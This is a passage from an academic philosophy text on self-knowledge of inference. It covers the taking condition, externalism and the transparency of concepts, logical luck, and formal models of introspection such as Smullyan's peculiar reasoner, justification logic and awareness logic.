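This account has trouble explaining Ana's sister, who reasoned that cancelled trains leave empty platforms, that the platform was empty, and that the train was therefore cancelled. Boghossian can say that she made an inference, though a bad one, because she took her premises to support her conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that she has a bad rule built in, since they leave open whether the logic of the mind is respectable, or that she relied on an unstated premise. Otherwise, an association or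 an interruption produced her thought, and under the third condition it isn't a bare inferential transition. This counts against the account, because people often make this mistake and feel that they are reasoning when they do.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are also stricter than common sense about steps that depend on subject matter. They say that a person can infer that apples are coloured from the fact that they are red only if she also has the thought that red things are coloured, and that otherwise the step is an association. Someone who has often made the inference may come to associate the thought that apples are red with the thought that they are coloured, and the step will still feel like an inference when it no longer is one. So Ana could be wrong about whether she inferred anything, and she could not tell from how the step felt.

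Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant that a person sometimes also endorses the transition she makes. They call a transition rich when she is disposed to endorse it by thinking, for example, "the platform is empty, therefore the train is cancelled". "Therefore" commits her to both facts and to the first supporting the second, while "if" would commit her to neither fact. To show that a person can make a transition without endorsing it, they describe a logician with a radical theory on which modus ponens is invalid. Her mind still has the rule built in, so when she thinks that apples are red and that red things are coloured, she goes on to think that apples are coloured. She may accept all three statements, but she rejects the step. If she also said that she never reasons by modus ponens, her theory would have led her to be wrong about her own rule.

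Bare transitions need not be conscious, and a thinker need not represent anything about them. Ana could therefore be wrong about which premises she used, their form, the rule, the direction of the inference, and whether she made an inference at all. Whether she can be wrong about using the same concept of snow twice is a separate question. Rich transitions need not be conscious either, because they require only that Ana would endorse the step if the thought arose, and it may never arise.

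### Evidence for automatic deduction

An account like this needs evidence that people respond to logical form without intending to. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely partly on an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012) that used flashed clauses. The flashed premise helped people take the step from p to q, which modus ponens allows, but not the step from q to p, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. People never consciously saw the flashed premise, so they could not have knowingly taken it to support anything.

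This difference is evidence against mere association only if associations work about equally well in both directions. If reading "if p then q" left a stronger link from the first clause to the second than from the second to the first, people could show the same pattern without using logic. A conditional worded "q if p" would help separate the two explanations because it reverses the order of the clauses.

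Handley and colleagues (2011) had people read modus ponens arguments and judge either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. The two can conflict, as when a valid argument concludes that a feather is heavy. People were quicker and more accurate when they judged the logic. Conflict made them slower and less accurate at judging believability but hardly affected their judgments of logic. So people seem to have registered whether the conclusion followed even when they were asked only about believability.

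The participants consciously read all the premises, so the result is evidence that people make deductions without being asked to, but not that they do so without noticing. It also concerns only one very easy form of inference, and some psychologists doubt that human reasoning operates on logical forms. Neither experiment included a comparison of what people did with what they said they had done. Nor does either settle whether inferring requires taking the premises to support the conclusion, since Boghossian accepts that such automatic transitions occur and says that his theory is about something else.

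### Grounds the thinker cannot identify

In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel argues that he can't set such transitions aside so easily. She holds that many transitions have the hallmarks of inference even though the people who make them are not aware of what they are responding to or why, and could not find out by reflection. She would therefore drop the requirement of self-awareness.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a case in which you are so absorbed in reading Descartes that you don't consciously register your front door opening and closing. A moment later you find that you believe your roommate is home. She is usually at her partner's, and the person who most often opens your door is your landlord, but you know that he is abroad. If the sound had merely triggered an association, you would have thought of the landlord. Your belief seems to depend on both your knowledge that he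 is abroad and a sound that you don't know you heard.

Their other example comes from research on effort justification. Marcus suffers a harsh initiation to join a fraternity and ends up liking it more than Trevor likes a similar one he joined without hazing. If association were at work, the bad experience should have put Marcus off. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think he reasoned, unconsciously, that he would be stupid to suffer all that for a poor club, that he isn't stupid, and that the club must therefore be excellent. They add that the effect disappears in people with lowered self-esteem, as one would expect if those people lacked the premise that they aren't stupid. On their account, Marcus would be badly wrong about his premises if he explained his enthusiasm by the quality of the members. But the premises are a theorist's reconstruction, and the self-esteem result shows only that people's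 view of themselves matters to the effect, not that it is a premise in an argument of this form.

Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, gives the main reason for not calling such processes a person's reasoning. People are good at judging others' emotions from small facial movements, but usually can't say what they went by. If Ana misreads a guard's expression, her mistake is more like falling for an optical illusion than like reasoning badly. Nobody would call her hasty or irresponsible, as they might if she had reasoned carelessly. Valaris thinks we hold people responsible for their inferences because these express their own view of the evidence.

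The philosopher Mark Richard argues that someone can be responsible for an inference without being aware of the process behind it. He imagines a man who thinks that the light won't go on and then finds himself believing that he probably pulled a wire loose when he changed the bulb. Processes that the man knows nothing about produced the belief, but he can decide whether to keep it, so he can be held responsible for it. Boghossian replies that this makes him responsible for the belief but not for the reasoning that produced it. He adds that to decide whether to keep the belief, the man would have to ask whether it really follows, and that would be explicit reasoning.

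Boghossian's reply is fair but limited, because responsibility depends less closely on awareness than he and Valaris suggest. An employer who finds an applicant untrustworthy and can't say why may have reacted to an accent. We would criticise his judgment if he had, even if he could never have discovered this by reflection.

This dispute is partly about what to call an inference, and Boghossian says that he is picking out the kind that matters to the theory of knowledge. But his narrower definition doesn't guarantee that people are reliable about their own reasoning. Suppose that Ana never consciously registered the empty platform, but it still produced her belief. On Siegel's view, she may have inferred the cancellation from a premise that she can't identify, while on Boghossian's she didn't infer it. She will still tell her friend that she worked it out from the snow. That answer is just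 as misleading on Boghossian's definition, which implies that she is wrong about having made an inference at all.

### Taking the wrong premises to be at work

Suppose, then, that every inference does require taking, and that Ana's taking was fully conscious. She noticed the platform, took it to support her conclusion, and drew the conclusion because of that. She also consciously took the snow to support it, and she could have defended either thought. Only the thought about the platform led her to believe that the train was cancelled, but when her friend rang, she gave the snow as her reason.

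The taking condition allows this. To take the snow to support a conclusion is to have a view about snow and trains. To know that the snow was her reason, Ana would also need to know that this view, and not her view of the platform, produced her belief. The condition requires that one of her views produced it, but doesn't require her to know which. The same holds for a disposition to endorse an inference. Ana is as ready to conclude that the train is cancelled from the snow as from the platform, though she made only one of these inferences.

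A reasoner can be wrong about the direction of an inference for the same reason. Tolliver's physics student takes the length of a pendulum to support a conclusion about its period, and its period to support a conclusion about its length. If she later misremembers which one she measured, she will report the inference backwards, even though she is right about which claims she took to support which.

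## Whether a thinker can mistake the logical form of her own thought

The physics student knows which claims she had in mind but not which way she reasoned. A thinker could also know which thoughts she had, and in what order, yet be wrong about their logical form. An argument is valid in form only if its repeated terms express the same concept each time. Ana's argument is not valid in form if "snow" means deep snow in the railway notice but a flurry when she uses it. To know the form of her inference, she therefore has to know whether she used one concept of snow or two.

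### The transparency thesis

Philosophers have traditionally assumed that she can find this out just by thinking. Boghossian, in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, discusses a precise version of the assumption. When a person's introspection is working normally, she can know by introspection alone whether any two thoughts she is now consciously having use the same concept or different ones. He splits this into two claims that can fail separately:

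- Transparency of sameness: if the two thoughts use the same concept, she can tell that they do.
- Transparency of difference: if they use different concepts, she can tell that they do.

The thesis is about comparing concepts. It does not cover knowing whether one believes something, which logicians model separately. It also does not cover what caused a thought, so Ana could compare her concepts perfectly and still be wrong about the platform.

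If sameness is not transparent, a thinker may accept two thoughts that contradict each other, or reject a valid inference because it seems invalid. If difference is not transparent, she may see a contradiction where there is none, or accept an invalid inference. In either case, she could not correct herself by reflection alone.

### Externalism about content

The cases that threaten transparency mostly assume externalism about content, the view that what a person is thinking depends partly on her relations to her surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued for it with a story about Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is made of XYZ instead of H2O. Gallegos (2015), in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*, retells the story with two duplicates, Oscar from Earth and Toscar from Twin Earth, neither of whom can tell the liquids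 apart. Each travels to the other's planet, points to a running tap and says, "That is water." Putnam thinks both are mistaken, because each man's word "water" applies to the liquid he grew up with. If so, the two have different concepts although nothing inside them differs.

Tyler Burge argued that a community can make the same kind of difference. As Boghossian's earlier paper *Content and Self-Knowledge* explains, someone who defers to speakers who use "arthritis" in the usual way has the concept of arthritis. A duplicate whose community uses the word for all rheumatoid ailments has a different concept.

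Externalism need not stop people from knowing what they are currently thinking. Burge pointed out that the thought "I am thinking that water quenches thirst" contains the thought it is about, so the two can't differ in content. But this argument covers only one thought at a time. According to *Content externalism and brute logical error* (Collins, 2008), most externalists concede that a person can't always tell by introspection whether two of her thoughts have the same content.

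### One concept mistaken for two

In Saul Kripke's example, Peter hears Ignace Paderewski play and comes to believe that Paderewski is a great pianist. Later he sees Paderewski, who is also the Polish prime minister, at a rally. Peter is sure that no politician could be a great musician, so he takes this to be a different man and believes that Paderewski is not a great pianist. On a Millian view of names, a name contributes only the person it names to a thought. Peter's beliefs then have the forms "a is F" and "a is not F", and he can't discover the contradiction by reflection.

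Peter would also reject a valid inference. He believes that Paderewski is a great pianist and that Paderewski is prime minister, from which it follows that some prime minister is a great pianist. Peter would say that this inference confuses two men with the same name. De Sá Pereira (2019), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, uses Roy Sorensen's word for this mistake, "univocation", the reverse of equivocation, in which a thinker treats a term with one meaning as if it had two.

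A follower of Frege can defend Peter by saying that a concept is a way of thinking about something, not the thing itself. On Frege's test, two concepts differ if a rational person could accept a thought containing one of them while rejecting the thought that results from replacing it with the other. Peter seems to do this, so he has two concepts of Paderewski and has not contradicted himself.

Brian Loar found a case in which a Fregean who also accepts Burge's view can't use this defence. Paul learns the word "chat" from his French nanny without ever seeing a cat, and he accepts that all chats have tails. He later visits English cousins who own a Manx cat, and learns that not all cats have tails. Because he defers to French speakers about "chat" and to English speakers about "cat", both words express the concept of a cat. His beliefs contradict each other, but he can't tell without learning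 more about what French people call a "chat".

### Two concepts mistaken for one

To produce the opposite mistake, Burge imagined a traveller who is unknowingly moved back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth, staying long enough each time to acquire the local concepts. Boghossian notes in his earlier paper that the traveller may keep both concepts, or each new one may displace the old.

Suppose he keeps both. On Twin Earth, he uses his old concept of water when he remembers his life on Earth, and his concept of twater when he thinks about the liquid around him. He believes that he has only one concept. Boghossian gives him an argument about the singer Luciano Pavarotti, whom he remembers from Earth. The traveller would put it like this:

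1. Whoever floats on water gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

But the contents of his thoughts may be these:

1. Whoever floats on twater gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

The thinker takes his argument to have the form "every F is G; a is F; so a is G", but its form is really "every F is G; a is H; so a is G". He equivocates between two liquids, one in the first premise and another in the second, so the argument is invalid, although its conclusion happens to be true.

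In a similar argument from *Unsafe reasoning* (Faria, 2009), the traveller looks at a glass on Twin Earth and reasons that he enjoyed playing in water as a child, that this glass is full of water, and that it is therefore full of the liquid he enjoyed playing in. If "water" changes its meaning between the premises, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Someone who equivocates in the ordinary way can find the fault by asking himself what he meant each time, but the traveller can't find it this way because he would answer "water" both times.

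If Burge is right that concepts depend on a community's usage, this can happen without anyone leaving Earth. Boghossian thinks people would then acquire such pairs of concepts all the time, as they move between groups that use words differently. De Sá Pereira adapts a fallacy from the logic textbooks: the end of a thing is its perfection; death is the end of life; so death is the perfection of life. A careful speaker can see that "end" means an aim in the first premise and a finish in the second. But in the adapted version, a man moves from a community that uses "end" only for aims to one that uses it only for finishes, unaware of the difference. He might remember the first premise from his father and pick up the second from his new neighbours. Ana would be in his position if she had adopted the railway staff's use of "snow" without learning how deep it had to be to count.

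The traveller's mistake is unlike the earlier ones, in which a person used some structure without noticing it. The difference between water and twater may not affect his thinking. If his mind has one inner symbol for both liquids, a built-in rule that responds to symbols will take him to the conclusion just as it would have on Earth. He would be right about the rule his mind applied, but wrong to think that the contents of his thoughts fitted it. Anyone who identifies a thought's form with the pattern of its inner symbols will say that he has the form right. But people want a valid form to guarantee that true premises lead to a true conclusion, and the glass example shows that this pattern doesn't.

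### Why adding a premise does not repair the argument

The traveller may have tacitly assumed that twater is water. If so, adding this false premise would make his argument valid, and his mistake would be no deeper than leaving a premise unstated. Some philosophers defend this reading.

Faria's example of two dogs shows how a thinker can mistake the logical form of his own thought. A man stops to pet a golden retriever in his neighbour's yard and thinks, "That's a very friendly dog." A couple of days later, he sees a golden retriever there that ignores him and tears around barking, and he thinks, "That's a very restless dog." He concludes that a dog in the neighbourhood is both friendly and restless. But the neighbour breeds retrievers, and the man saw two dogs from the same litter. He thinks he has reasoned "a is F; a is G; so something is both F and G", but the form of his reasoning was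 "a is F; b is G; so something is both F and G".

Adding "a is b" would make this valid, but the man never thought of two dogs and judged them to be one. If he had thought about "the dog I met on Tuesday" and "the dog I met on Friday", he would have needed a premise identifying them, and he could have asked whether it was true. But "that dog" seemed to pick out the same animal both times, so the question did not arise.

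Faria (2021), in *Time, Thought, and Vulnerability*, adds a regress argument that he credits to John Campbell. Suppose the man does need a premise that the dog in his first thought is the dog in his second. That premise mentions both dogs again, so he would need another premise that the dog it mentions first is the dog in his first thought, and so on without end. The regress resembles Lewis Carroll's, except that the man would keep adding assumptions about dogs, where Carroll's Achilles kept adding rules. To reason at all, a thinker must at some point rely on a repeated term standing for the same thing, without a premise to that effect.

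Boghossian raises a further problem with the traveller's case. The traveller couldn't deliberately think that twater is water, because he believes he has only one concept. If he had the thought by accident, he would mistake it for the thought that water is water. This is odd, because a person who has two concepts can normally combine them. Anyone who has the concepts of coriander and diamond, for example, can ask whether coriander is diamond. Boghossian leaves open whether this shows that people can't always combine the concepts they have, or that the traveller doesn't really have both. If he doesn't have both, he isn't failing to notice a difference between them, and his case doesn't threaten transparency.

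Someone who has forgotten a premise can often find it by going through what she believes. But the man with the dogs could write down every sentence he reasoned from, and the written argument would still look valid.

### Three claims that can't all be true

Boghossian sets out the problem as three attractive claims, of which at least one must be false:

- A rational thinker can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by introspection alone.
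- The traveller cannot.
- The traveller is fully rational.

The first claim matters because it helps to separate lacking information from mishandling it. If someone secretly removed a person's brain last night and now feeds it false experiences, she will believe many falsehoods about her surroundings, but we wouldn't call her irrational for that, as we would if she contradicted herself. "Water boils at 100 degrees" and "H2O does not boil at 100 degrees" can't both be true, yet someone who knows no chemistry could reasonably believe both. She could not reasonably believe that water boils at 100 degrees and also that it doesn't. If she sometimes needed chemistry to discover that she was contradicting herself in this second way, it would be hard to explain why contradiction, unlike ordinary error, is a failure of reason.

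### Denying that the traveller commits a fallacy

Michael Tye (1998) rejected the second claim by denying that the traveller has two concepts. On his view, the concept of twater replaces the concept of water, so the traveller thinks about twater throughout. The Pavarotti argument is then valid, but its second premise is false because Pavarotti never floated on twater. The drawback is that moving house can turn a true memory into a false belief even if the traveller forgets nothing. Peter Ludlow accepts this, and says that the function of memory is to give information about the past in terms of one's present environment. Faria doubts that this counts as remembering.

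Burge (1998) accepts that the traveller has both concepts but argues that memory preserves the content of the original thought and that the rest of the argument inherits it, just as "she" gets its reference from "Laura" in "Laura was confident that she would get the prize". On this view, if the traveller starts from his memory of Pavarotti, he is thinking about water in the other premise too, and his argument is valid with true premises. In the argument about the glass, the premise "this glass is full of water" becomes false because it is about H2O.

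De Sá Pereira objects that the traveller still doesn't know which argument he has given. If he had started from a thought about twater, the same words would have expressed a different argument, also valid but with a false premise, and he would have noticed no difference. The objection seems right, and it also applies to Tye's proposal. On both proposals the traveller commits no fallacy, but neither gives him a way to know what he was reasoning about. Neither proposal helps Paul, who hasn't been moved between planets and whose trouble is that one concept seems to him to be two.

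### Accepting that rationality can depend on luck

In *Logical Luck*, Sorensen (1998) asks whether a person who equivocates is always at fault. He and Faria give up the third claim, that the traveller is fully rational. They compare the traveller's case with moral luck. Two drivers go through a red light, and only one of them hits a child. Many people feel that this driver is more to blame, though he drove no worse. Similarly, two reasoners may go through what seem to them the same steps, but only one reasons validly, because her surroundings have stayed the same.

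The obvious problem is that these two seem equally good at reasoning. Boghossian wrote in 1992 that it was "implausible in the extreme" to say otherwise. Faria thinks the science fiction makes this reply look better than it is, because the traveller in the story couldn't have found out. The man with the dogs could have remembered what his neighbour did for a living, so his ignorance was inexcusable. Faria thinks philosophers have neglected such cases.

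Faria still holds that people can usually tell by reflection whether an inference is valid. For example, a thinker can tell by reflection that the inference from "everything must perish" to "Turandot must perish" is valid if "Turandot" names something. She either knows from another source that it does or assumes so at some risk.

This describes everyday reasoning well, but it gives little reason to call the traveller irrational. The traveller overlooked nothing, whereas the man with the dogs was careless with evidence he had, which anyone would count as mishandling information.

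Two recent papers disagree about how much the reasoner's own point of view should count. De Sa Pereira (2024), in *The Role of Externalism in Unsafe but Rational Reasoning*, agrees with Faria that reasoning depends on luck but denies that bad luck makes anyone irrational. He thinks both Faria and Boghossian make reasoning too intellectual. Many animals make transitive inferences, such as working out that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C. The inference works only if B is the same animal both times, but the animal making it need not be able to check by introspection that it used one concept of B. Boghossian could reply that his thesis is about thinkers with a working faculty of introspection. But if such animals count as rational, the first of the three claims is false as it stands.

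Bergman (2024), by contrast, argues in *Internalism and culpable irrationality* that if people are sometimes to blame for being irrational, their rationality can't depend only on how things appear to them. If he is right, we can't excuse the man with the dogs simply because his argument made sense to him.

### Giving up the link between reason and logic

Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye reject the first claim in *Seven Puzzles of Thought* (2012). In their example, someone hears the argument that all reindeer have four legs and Rudolph is a reindeer, so Rudolph has four legs. Unknown to her, the speaker uses "Rudolph" for a reindeer in the premise and for a human in the conclusion. The argument is invalid, but it is reasonable for her to accept it if she has good reason to think the name is unambiguous. They say the same about the traveller.

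Boghossian takes them to hold that a person can be rational either by avoiding fallacies or by having a rational second-order belief that her inferences contain none. He objects that the traveller could hardly have such a belief without framing it in terms of words, for example "the concept I express by 'water' in one premise is the one I express by it in the other". Many thinkers who might be in the traveller's situation don't have the concept of a concept.

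The account also faces a regress. The second-order belief has to be rational, and the thinker may have inferred it. If she did, that inference must either be free of fallacy or have the support of a rational third-order belief, which raises the same question. And if a thinker can be wrong about whether she has used the same concept twice, she can make that mistake with the concepts in the second-order belief, and with those in any further belief about them.

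Sainsbury and Tye replied in a postscript that no such belief is needed. A person can treat two uses of a concept as the same without believing that they are. She can be reasonable simply in not suspecting a switch, just as a reader is reasonable in not believing that her book will explode in ten seconds. Treating the uses as the same shows in what a person does. For example, if someone rewords the traveller's second premise as "Pavarotti once floated on it", the traveller will carry on as though nothing has changed.

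Boghossian has some sympathy with this, because he thinks that taking premises to support a conclusion involves taking their repeated terms in the same sense. But careless people treat their concepts this way too. He cites a television pundit who praised self-reliance by saying that he had been on welfare and food stamps and no one had helped him. The pundit behaved as if he had been consistent, and he wasn't justified in that. One might object that the pundit could have seen his contradiction, while the traveller's equivocation was hidden. Boghossian answers that this assumes the point in dispute, that the sameness or difference of one's own concepts can be hidden from introspection.

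That answer requires too much of Sainsbury and Tye. They can describe the difference without any theory of rationality. The pundit would have found his mistake with a moment's thought, whereas the traveller could think for years without finding his. Sainsbury and Tye still need to explain when it is reasonable to treat two uses as the same, and Boghossian is right that the absence of suspicion isn't enough, since the pundit had no suspicions either. According to de Sá Pereira, their later reply, *Counting concepts* (2015), grants for the sake of argument that the traveller keeps both concepts.

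### If externalism is false

Boghossian originally meant the traveller as an argument against externalism. An internalist, who holds that content depends only on what is inside the thinker, can say that the traveller has one concept of water wherever he is. *Inferential Rationality and Internalistic Scarecrows* (Faria 2015) describes a man who has been moved to Twin Earth overnight and hears a lecture by a double of the philosopher Ernest Sosa. He remembers that Sosa attended a certain conference, and infers that the man he heard today attended it. The internalist will say that "Sosa" refers to the same philosopher throughout and that the inference is valid. On this view, the listener has made an ordinary mistake about who was speaking, so his premise "the man I heard today is Sosa" is false.

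This deals with the water and Sosa examples, but not with words such as "this", "here" and "now", whose reference shifts on any theory. Suppose someone knows that Laura is singing and, a little later, that Laura is dancing. If he infers that someone is both singing and dancing, he has overlooked that the time he was thinking about had changed. De Sá Pereira describes a person who sees a yellow cube and later sees another just like it in the same place. He doubts that, even if content is all in the head, she could tell by introspection whether she has one concept of "that cube" or two.

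De Sá Pereira allows that Boghossian could exempt such words from his thesis, on the ground that "here" has no content until someone uses it somewhere. But this would exempt much of everyday reasoning, which is often about this dog or that train. Ana might look through the ticket-hall window and think, "That platform is empty," then climb the stairs, look across the tracks and think, "That platform is mine." If she concludes that her platform is empty when she has looked at two different ones, she has made the same mistake as the man with the dogs, and she may be unable to detect it from her thoughts alone.

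## Formal models of a consistent reasoner that misdescribes itself

The man with the dogs was wrong about the form of his inference, and the inference itself was invalid. But logicians have built models in which someone with perfect logic and consistent beliefs is still wrong about herself.

### Believing something and believing that one does not

Let Bp mean "the reasoner believes p", and let ¬ mean "not". Raymond Smullyan, in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, calls a reasoner peculiar if, for some p, he believes p and also believes that he does not believe p. In symbols, Bp and B¬Bp are both true. The second belief is false, but it doesn't contradict the first, because it is about what he believes rather than about p.

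Suppose Ana allows an extra hour for every important journey because she believes that her line is unreliable, but she also believes that she has no such belief. She is then a peculiar reasoner with respect to p, where p is "the line is unreliable".

To prove that her beliefs are consistent, logicians use possible worlds. A world is a complete way things might be, including what Ana believes. One world "sees" another if the second fits everything Ana believes in the first. She believes whatever is true at every world that her own world sees. Three worlds are enough:

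| World | Worlds it sees | Is p true there? | Does Ana believe p there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | v only | either | yes |
| v | u only | yes | no |
| u | u only | no | no |

Ana is actually at world w, which sees only world v. Since p is true at v, she believes p at w. At v she does not believe p, because v sees u, where p is false. "Ana does not believe p" is therefore true at v, so at w she also believes that she does not believe p. Her beliefs at w are consistent because they are all true together at v.

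In this model she even believes that she believes p is false, because p is false at the only world accessible from v. If a world where p is true were also accessible from v, she would believe that she is undecided about p.

Smullyan doubted that a person could really be peculiar, though he granted that logic allows it. One could say that Ana only half believes the line is unreliable. But Smullyan showed how a reasoner could argue himself into being peculiar. On an imaginary island, knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor accepts the rules of the island, reasons perfectly, and is confident that he will never be peculiar.

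The visitor reasons that if he came to believe that the native was a knight, he would also believe what the native said. He would then believe that the native was a knight and that he did not believe it, which would make him peculiar. He is sure that this can't happen, so he concludes that he will never believe that the native is a knight. But that is what the native said, so the visitor concludes that the native is a knight, and his trust that he wasn't peculiar has made him peculiar.

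### What positive introspection rules out

The usual way to exclude peculiar reasoners is to assume positive introspection, the rule that anyone who believes something believes that she believes it. In symbols, Bp → BBp. Smullyan calls a reasoner who obeys it "normal", and proves that a normal reasoner with perfect logic can be peculiar only if he is inconsistent:

1. He believes p, and he believes that he does not believe p (Bp and B¬Bp).
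2. Because he believes p, positive introspection gives him the belief that he believes p (BBp).
3. He now believes both Bp and ¬Bp, which contradict each other.

So a consistent reasoner with positive introspection cannot be peculiar. In a possible-world model, positive introspection holds if, whenever one world sees a second and the second sees a third, the first also sees the third. If this condition held in Ana's model, w would see u, where p is false, so she would not believe p at w.

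A reasoner who obeys the rule can still make the opposite mistake of thinking that she believes flying is safe when she does not. A consistent reasoner cannot make this mistake if she obeys negative introspection, the rule that anyone who does not believe something believes that she does not believe it (¬Bp → B¬Bp).

If the visitor obeys positive introspection, knows that he does, and believes that he will always be consistent, the native's remark will make him inconsistent. Smullyan uses this as a model of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Under that theorem, certain formal systems, including standard arithmetic, can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent.

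### From beliefs to reasons

These models describe what someone believes but leave out her reasons. If p is "the train is cancelled", Bp is the same whether her reason for believing p is the platform or the snow. Justification logic replaces B with terms that stand for particular reasons. Sergei Artemov introduced it in the 1990s, and Melvin Fitting later supplied possible-world models for it. *Justification Logic* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that t:F means that t is a justification for F.

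The application axiom describes how reasons combine:

s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G)

If s justifies "if F then G", and t justifies F, then s and t applied together justify G. Ana's memory of weekday mornings justifies "if the platform is empty, the train is cancelled", and her glance justifies "the platform is empty". So (memory·glance):cancelled is true. What she has heard about snow and her sight of the flakes give her another justification, (hearsay·flakes):cancelled. The two terms record different routes to the same conclusion.

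How someone reaches a belief can affect whether they know it. In an example from Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke, a driver sees a real red barn in a district full of fake barns. She can't know it is a barn just from its looking like one, because she could easily have been looking at a fake. But she knows that it is a red barn, since none of the fakes are red, and it follows that it is a barn. Justification logic uses separate terms for these two reasons to believe it is a barn, so one can yield knowledge while the other doesn't.

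A further axiom, the checker axiom, extends positive introspection to reasons:

t:F → !t:(t:F)

The term !t stands for a justification of the claim that t justifies F. If t is a mathematical proof, !t might be a referee's report that the proof is correct, or the output of a program that verified it. For Ana, !(memory·glance) would justify the claim that her memory and glance justify believing that the train is cancelled.

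Without this axiom, Ana can have a reason and no reason to think that she has it. She can even have a reason to deny it. Suppose she is convinced that she never learns anything from how busy platforms are. Call this conviction r. She may then have both of these:

- (memory·glance):cancelled
- r:¬((memory·glance):cancelled)

Two worlds are enough to show that this is consistent. The first is Ana's actual situation. At the second, the platform is empty, snow is falling and the train is cancelled. Only the second world is accessible from either world. In these models, t:F is true at a world if t is admissible evidence for F there and F is true at every world accessible from it. Ana's memory is admissible evidence about empty platforms and cancellations at the first world but not at the second. At the first world, r is admissible evidence for the claim that her memory and glance do not justify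 her conclusion. Both statements in the list are then true at the first world, and no contradiction is true at the second. Her evidence about snow can be admissible at both worlds, so she can be right that the snow supports her conclusion.

In this model Ana is right about what she believes and what she doesn't. Only the second world is accessible from either world, so she has the same beliefs at each, and positive and negative introspection hold for belief. Her mistake is only about her reasons. A reasoner could therefore list her beliefs perfectly and still misdescribe what supports them.

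The checker axiom rules this out in the same way that positive introspection rules out the peculiar reasoner. It would give Ana a justification for the same claim that r justifies her in denying, and she could then use the application axiom to combine the two into a justification for a contradiction.

### Why admissible evidence is not basing

The formula t:F does not mean that t produced the belief in F, so (memory·glance):cancelled does not mean that Ana believes the train is cancelled because of her memory and her glance. Giordani (2015) comes close to this causal reading when he glosses t:F as meaning that F is known "in virtue of justifier t". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares admissible evidence to testimony that a court allows a jury to consider but that the jury may not find conclusive.

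The axioms count against a causal reading. If t:F meant that t caused the belief in F, the application axiom would imply that everyone has already drawn every conclusion her reasons allow. Most versions of the logic also have a sum axiom, under which if s justifies a claim, then s and t together also justify it, whatever t is. The encyclopedia's example is a two-volume set in which one volume contains all the evidence needed. It is reasonable to say that the set justifies the claim, but someone who read only that volume didn't base her belief on the other.

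Both (memory·glance):cancelled and (hearsay·flakes):cancelled are true of Ana whether she reasoned from the platform, reasoned from the snow, or merely associated snow with cancelled trains. The checker axiom would give her a justification for saying that each reason supports her conclusion, but her friend wants to know which one she used, and the axiom wouldn't help her answer. A model that represented this would have to mark the reason she used, and neither axiom would require Ana to be right about which reason was marked.

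### Premises outside awareness

A person may also leave out a premise because she never thinks of it. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published models of this in 1988, and Schipper (2014) explains them in *Awareness*. Each world has a list of the sentences the person is aware of there. She knows a sentence implicitly if it is true at every world she considers possible. She knows it explicitly if it is also on her list.

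Schipper illustrates this with a firm worth $100 a share. The owner is aware only of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, and the potential buyer is aware only of a possible innovation that would add $20. The owner doesn't know whether the lawsuit will happen, but he can ask himself whether it will. He can't ask this about the innovation, because no sentence about it is on his list.

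The same device can represent an unnoticed premise, if we replace Schipper's "knowledge" with "belief". Ana may implicitly believe that an empty platform means a cancelled train, while only the sentences about snow and the cancellation are on her list. She then has an explicit conclusion and an implicit premise. Unlike the peculiar reasoner, she doesn't deny having the premise, because she has no view about whether she has it.

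With these lists, someone can also explicitly believe something without explicitly believing that she believes it. This happens if "the train is cancelled" is on Ana's list but "I believe that the train is cancelled" isn't. Many economists rule this out by assuming that anyone aware of the basic sentences is aware of everything built from them, including statements about her own knowledge of them. Schipper notes that this assumption is "not completely innocent", since people sometimes fail to connect thoughts they can have separately.

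Fagin and Halpern left open whether being unaware of something means lacking the idea of it or just not thinking about it. The difference matters for Ana, who would recognise the premise about platforms at once if her friend mentioned it. Their lists are also so permissive that, according to the encyclopedia, someone could explicitly know "A and B" while being aware of neither A nor B.

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) also describes an agent as a "society of minds" with separate clusters of beliefs that may contradict each other. Such an agent could believe p in one cluster and, in another, believe that she does not believe p, though neither cluster contains a contradiction. Smullyan's proof wouldn't apply to her, because it depends on her combining the two beliefs.

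### Whether introspection axioms are true of real reasoners

A logician can add or drop these axioms at will, but whether people satisfy them is a separate matter. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people lack guaranteed access to almost any of their own states. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, the person is in a position to know that it does. Feeling cold seems a good candidate. Williamson imagines someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to how she feels, but she can't detect any change from one millisecond to the next. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, breaks the argument into five premises:

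1. If she feels cold at a given moment, she is in a position to know it. (This is the assumption that feeling cold is luminous.)
2. If she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she does know it, because she is doing everything she can to find out.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. She feels cold at dawn.
5. She does not feel cold at noon.

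The first, second and fourth premises imply that she knows at dawn that she feels cold. The third then implies that she feels cold a millisecond later, so she knows it then too. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fifth premise. Williamson concludes that the first premise is false, and that at some moment she feels cold without being in a position to know it.

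The argument depends most on the third premise. It resembles the claim that losing one hair never makes anyone bald, which also seems true at each step and leads to an absurd result. Williamson therefore supports it by requiring that knowledge be safe from error. Someone who believes out of pessimism that her lottery ticket will lose doesn't know this, even if she is right, because the balls could easily have fallen differently and made her wrong.

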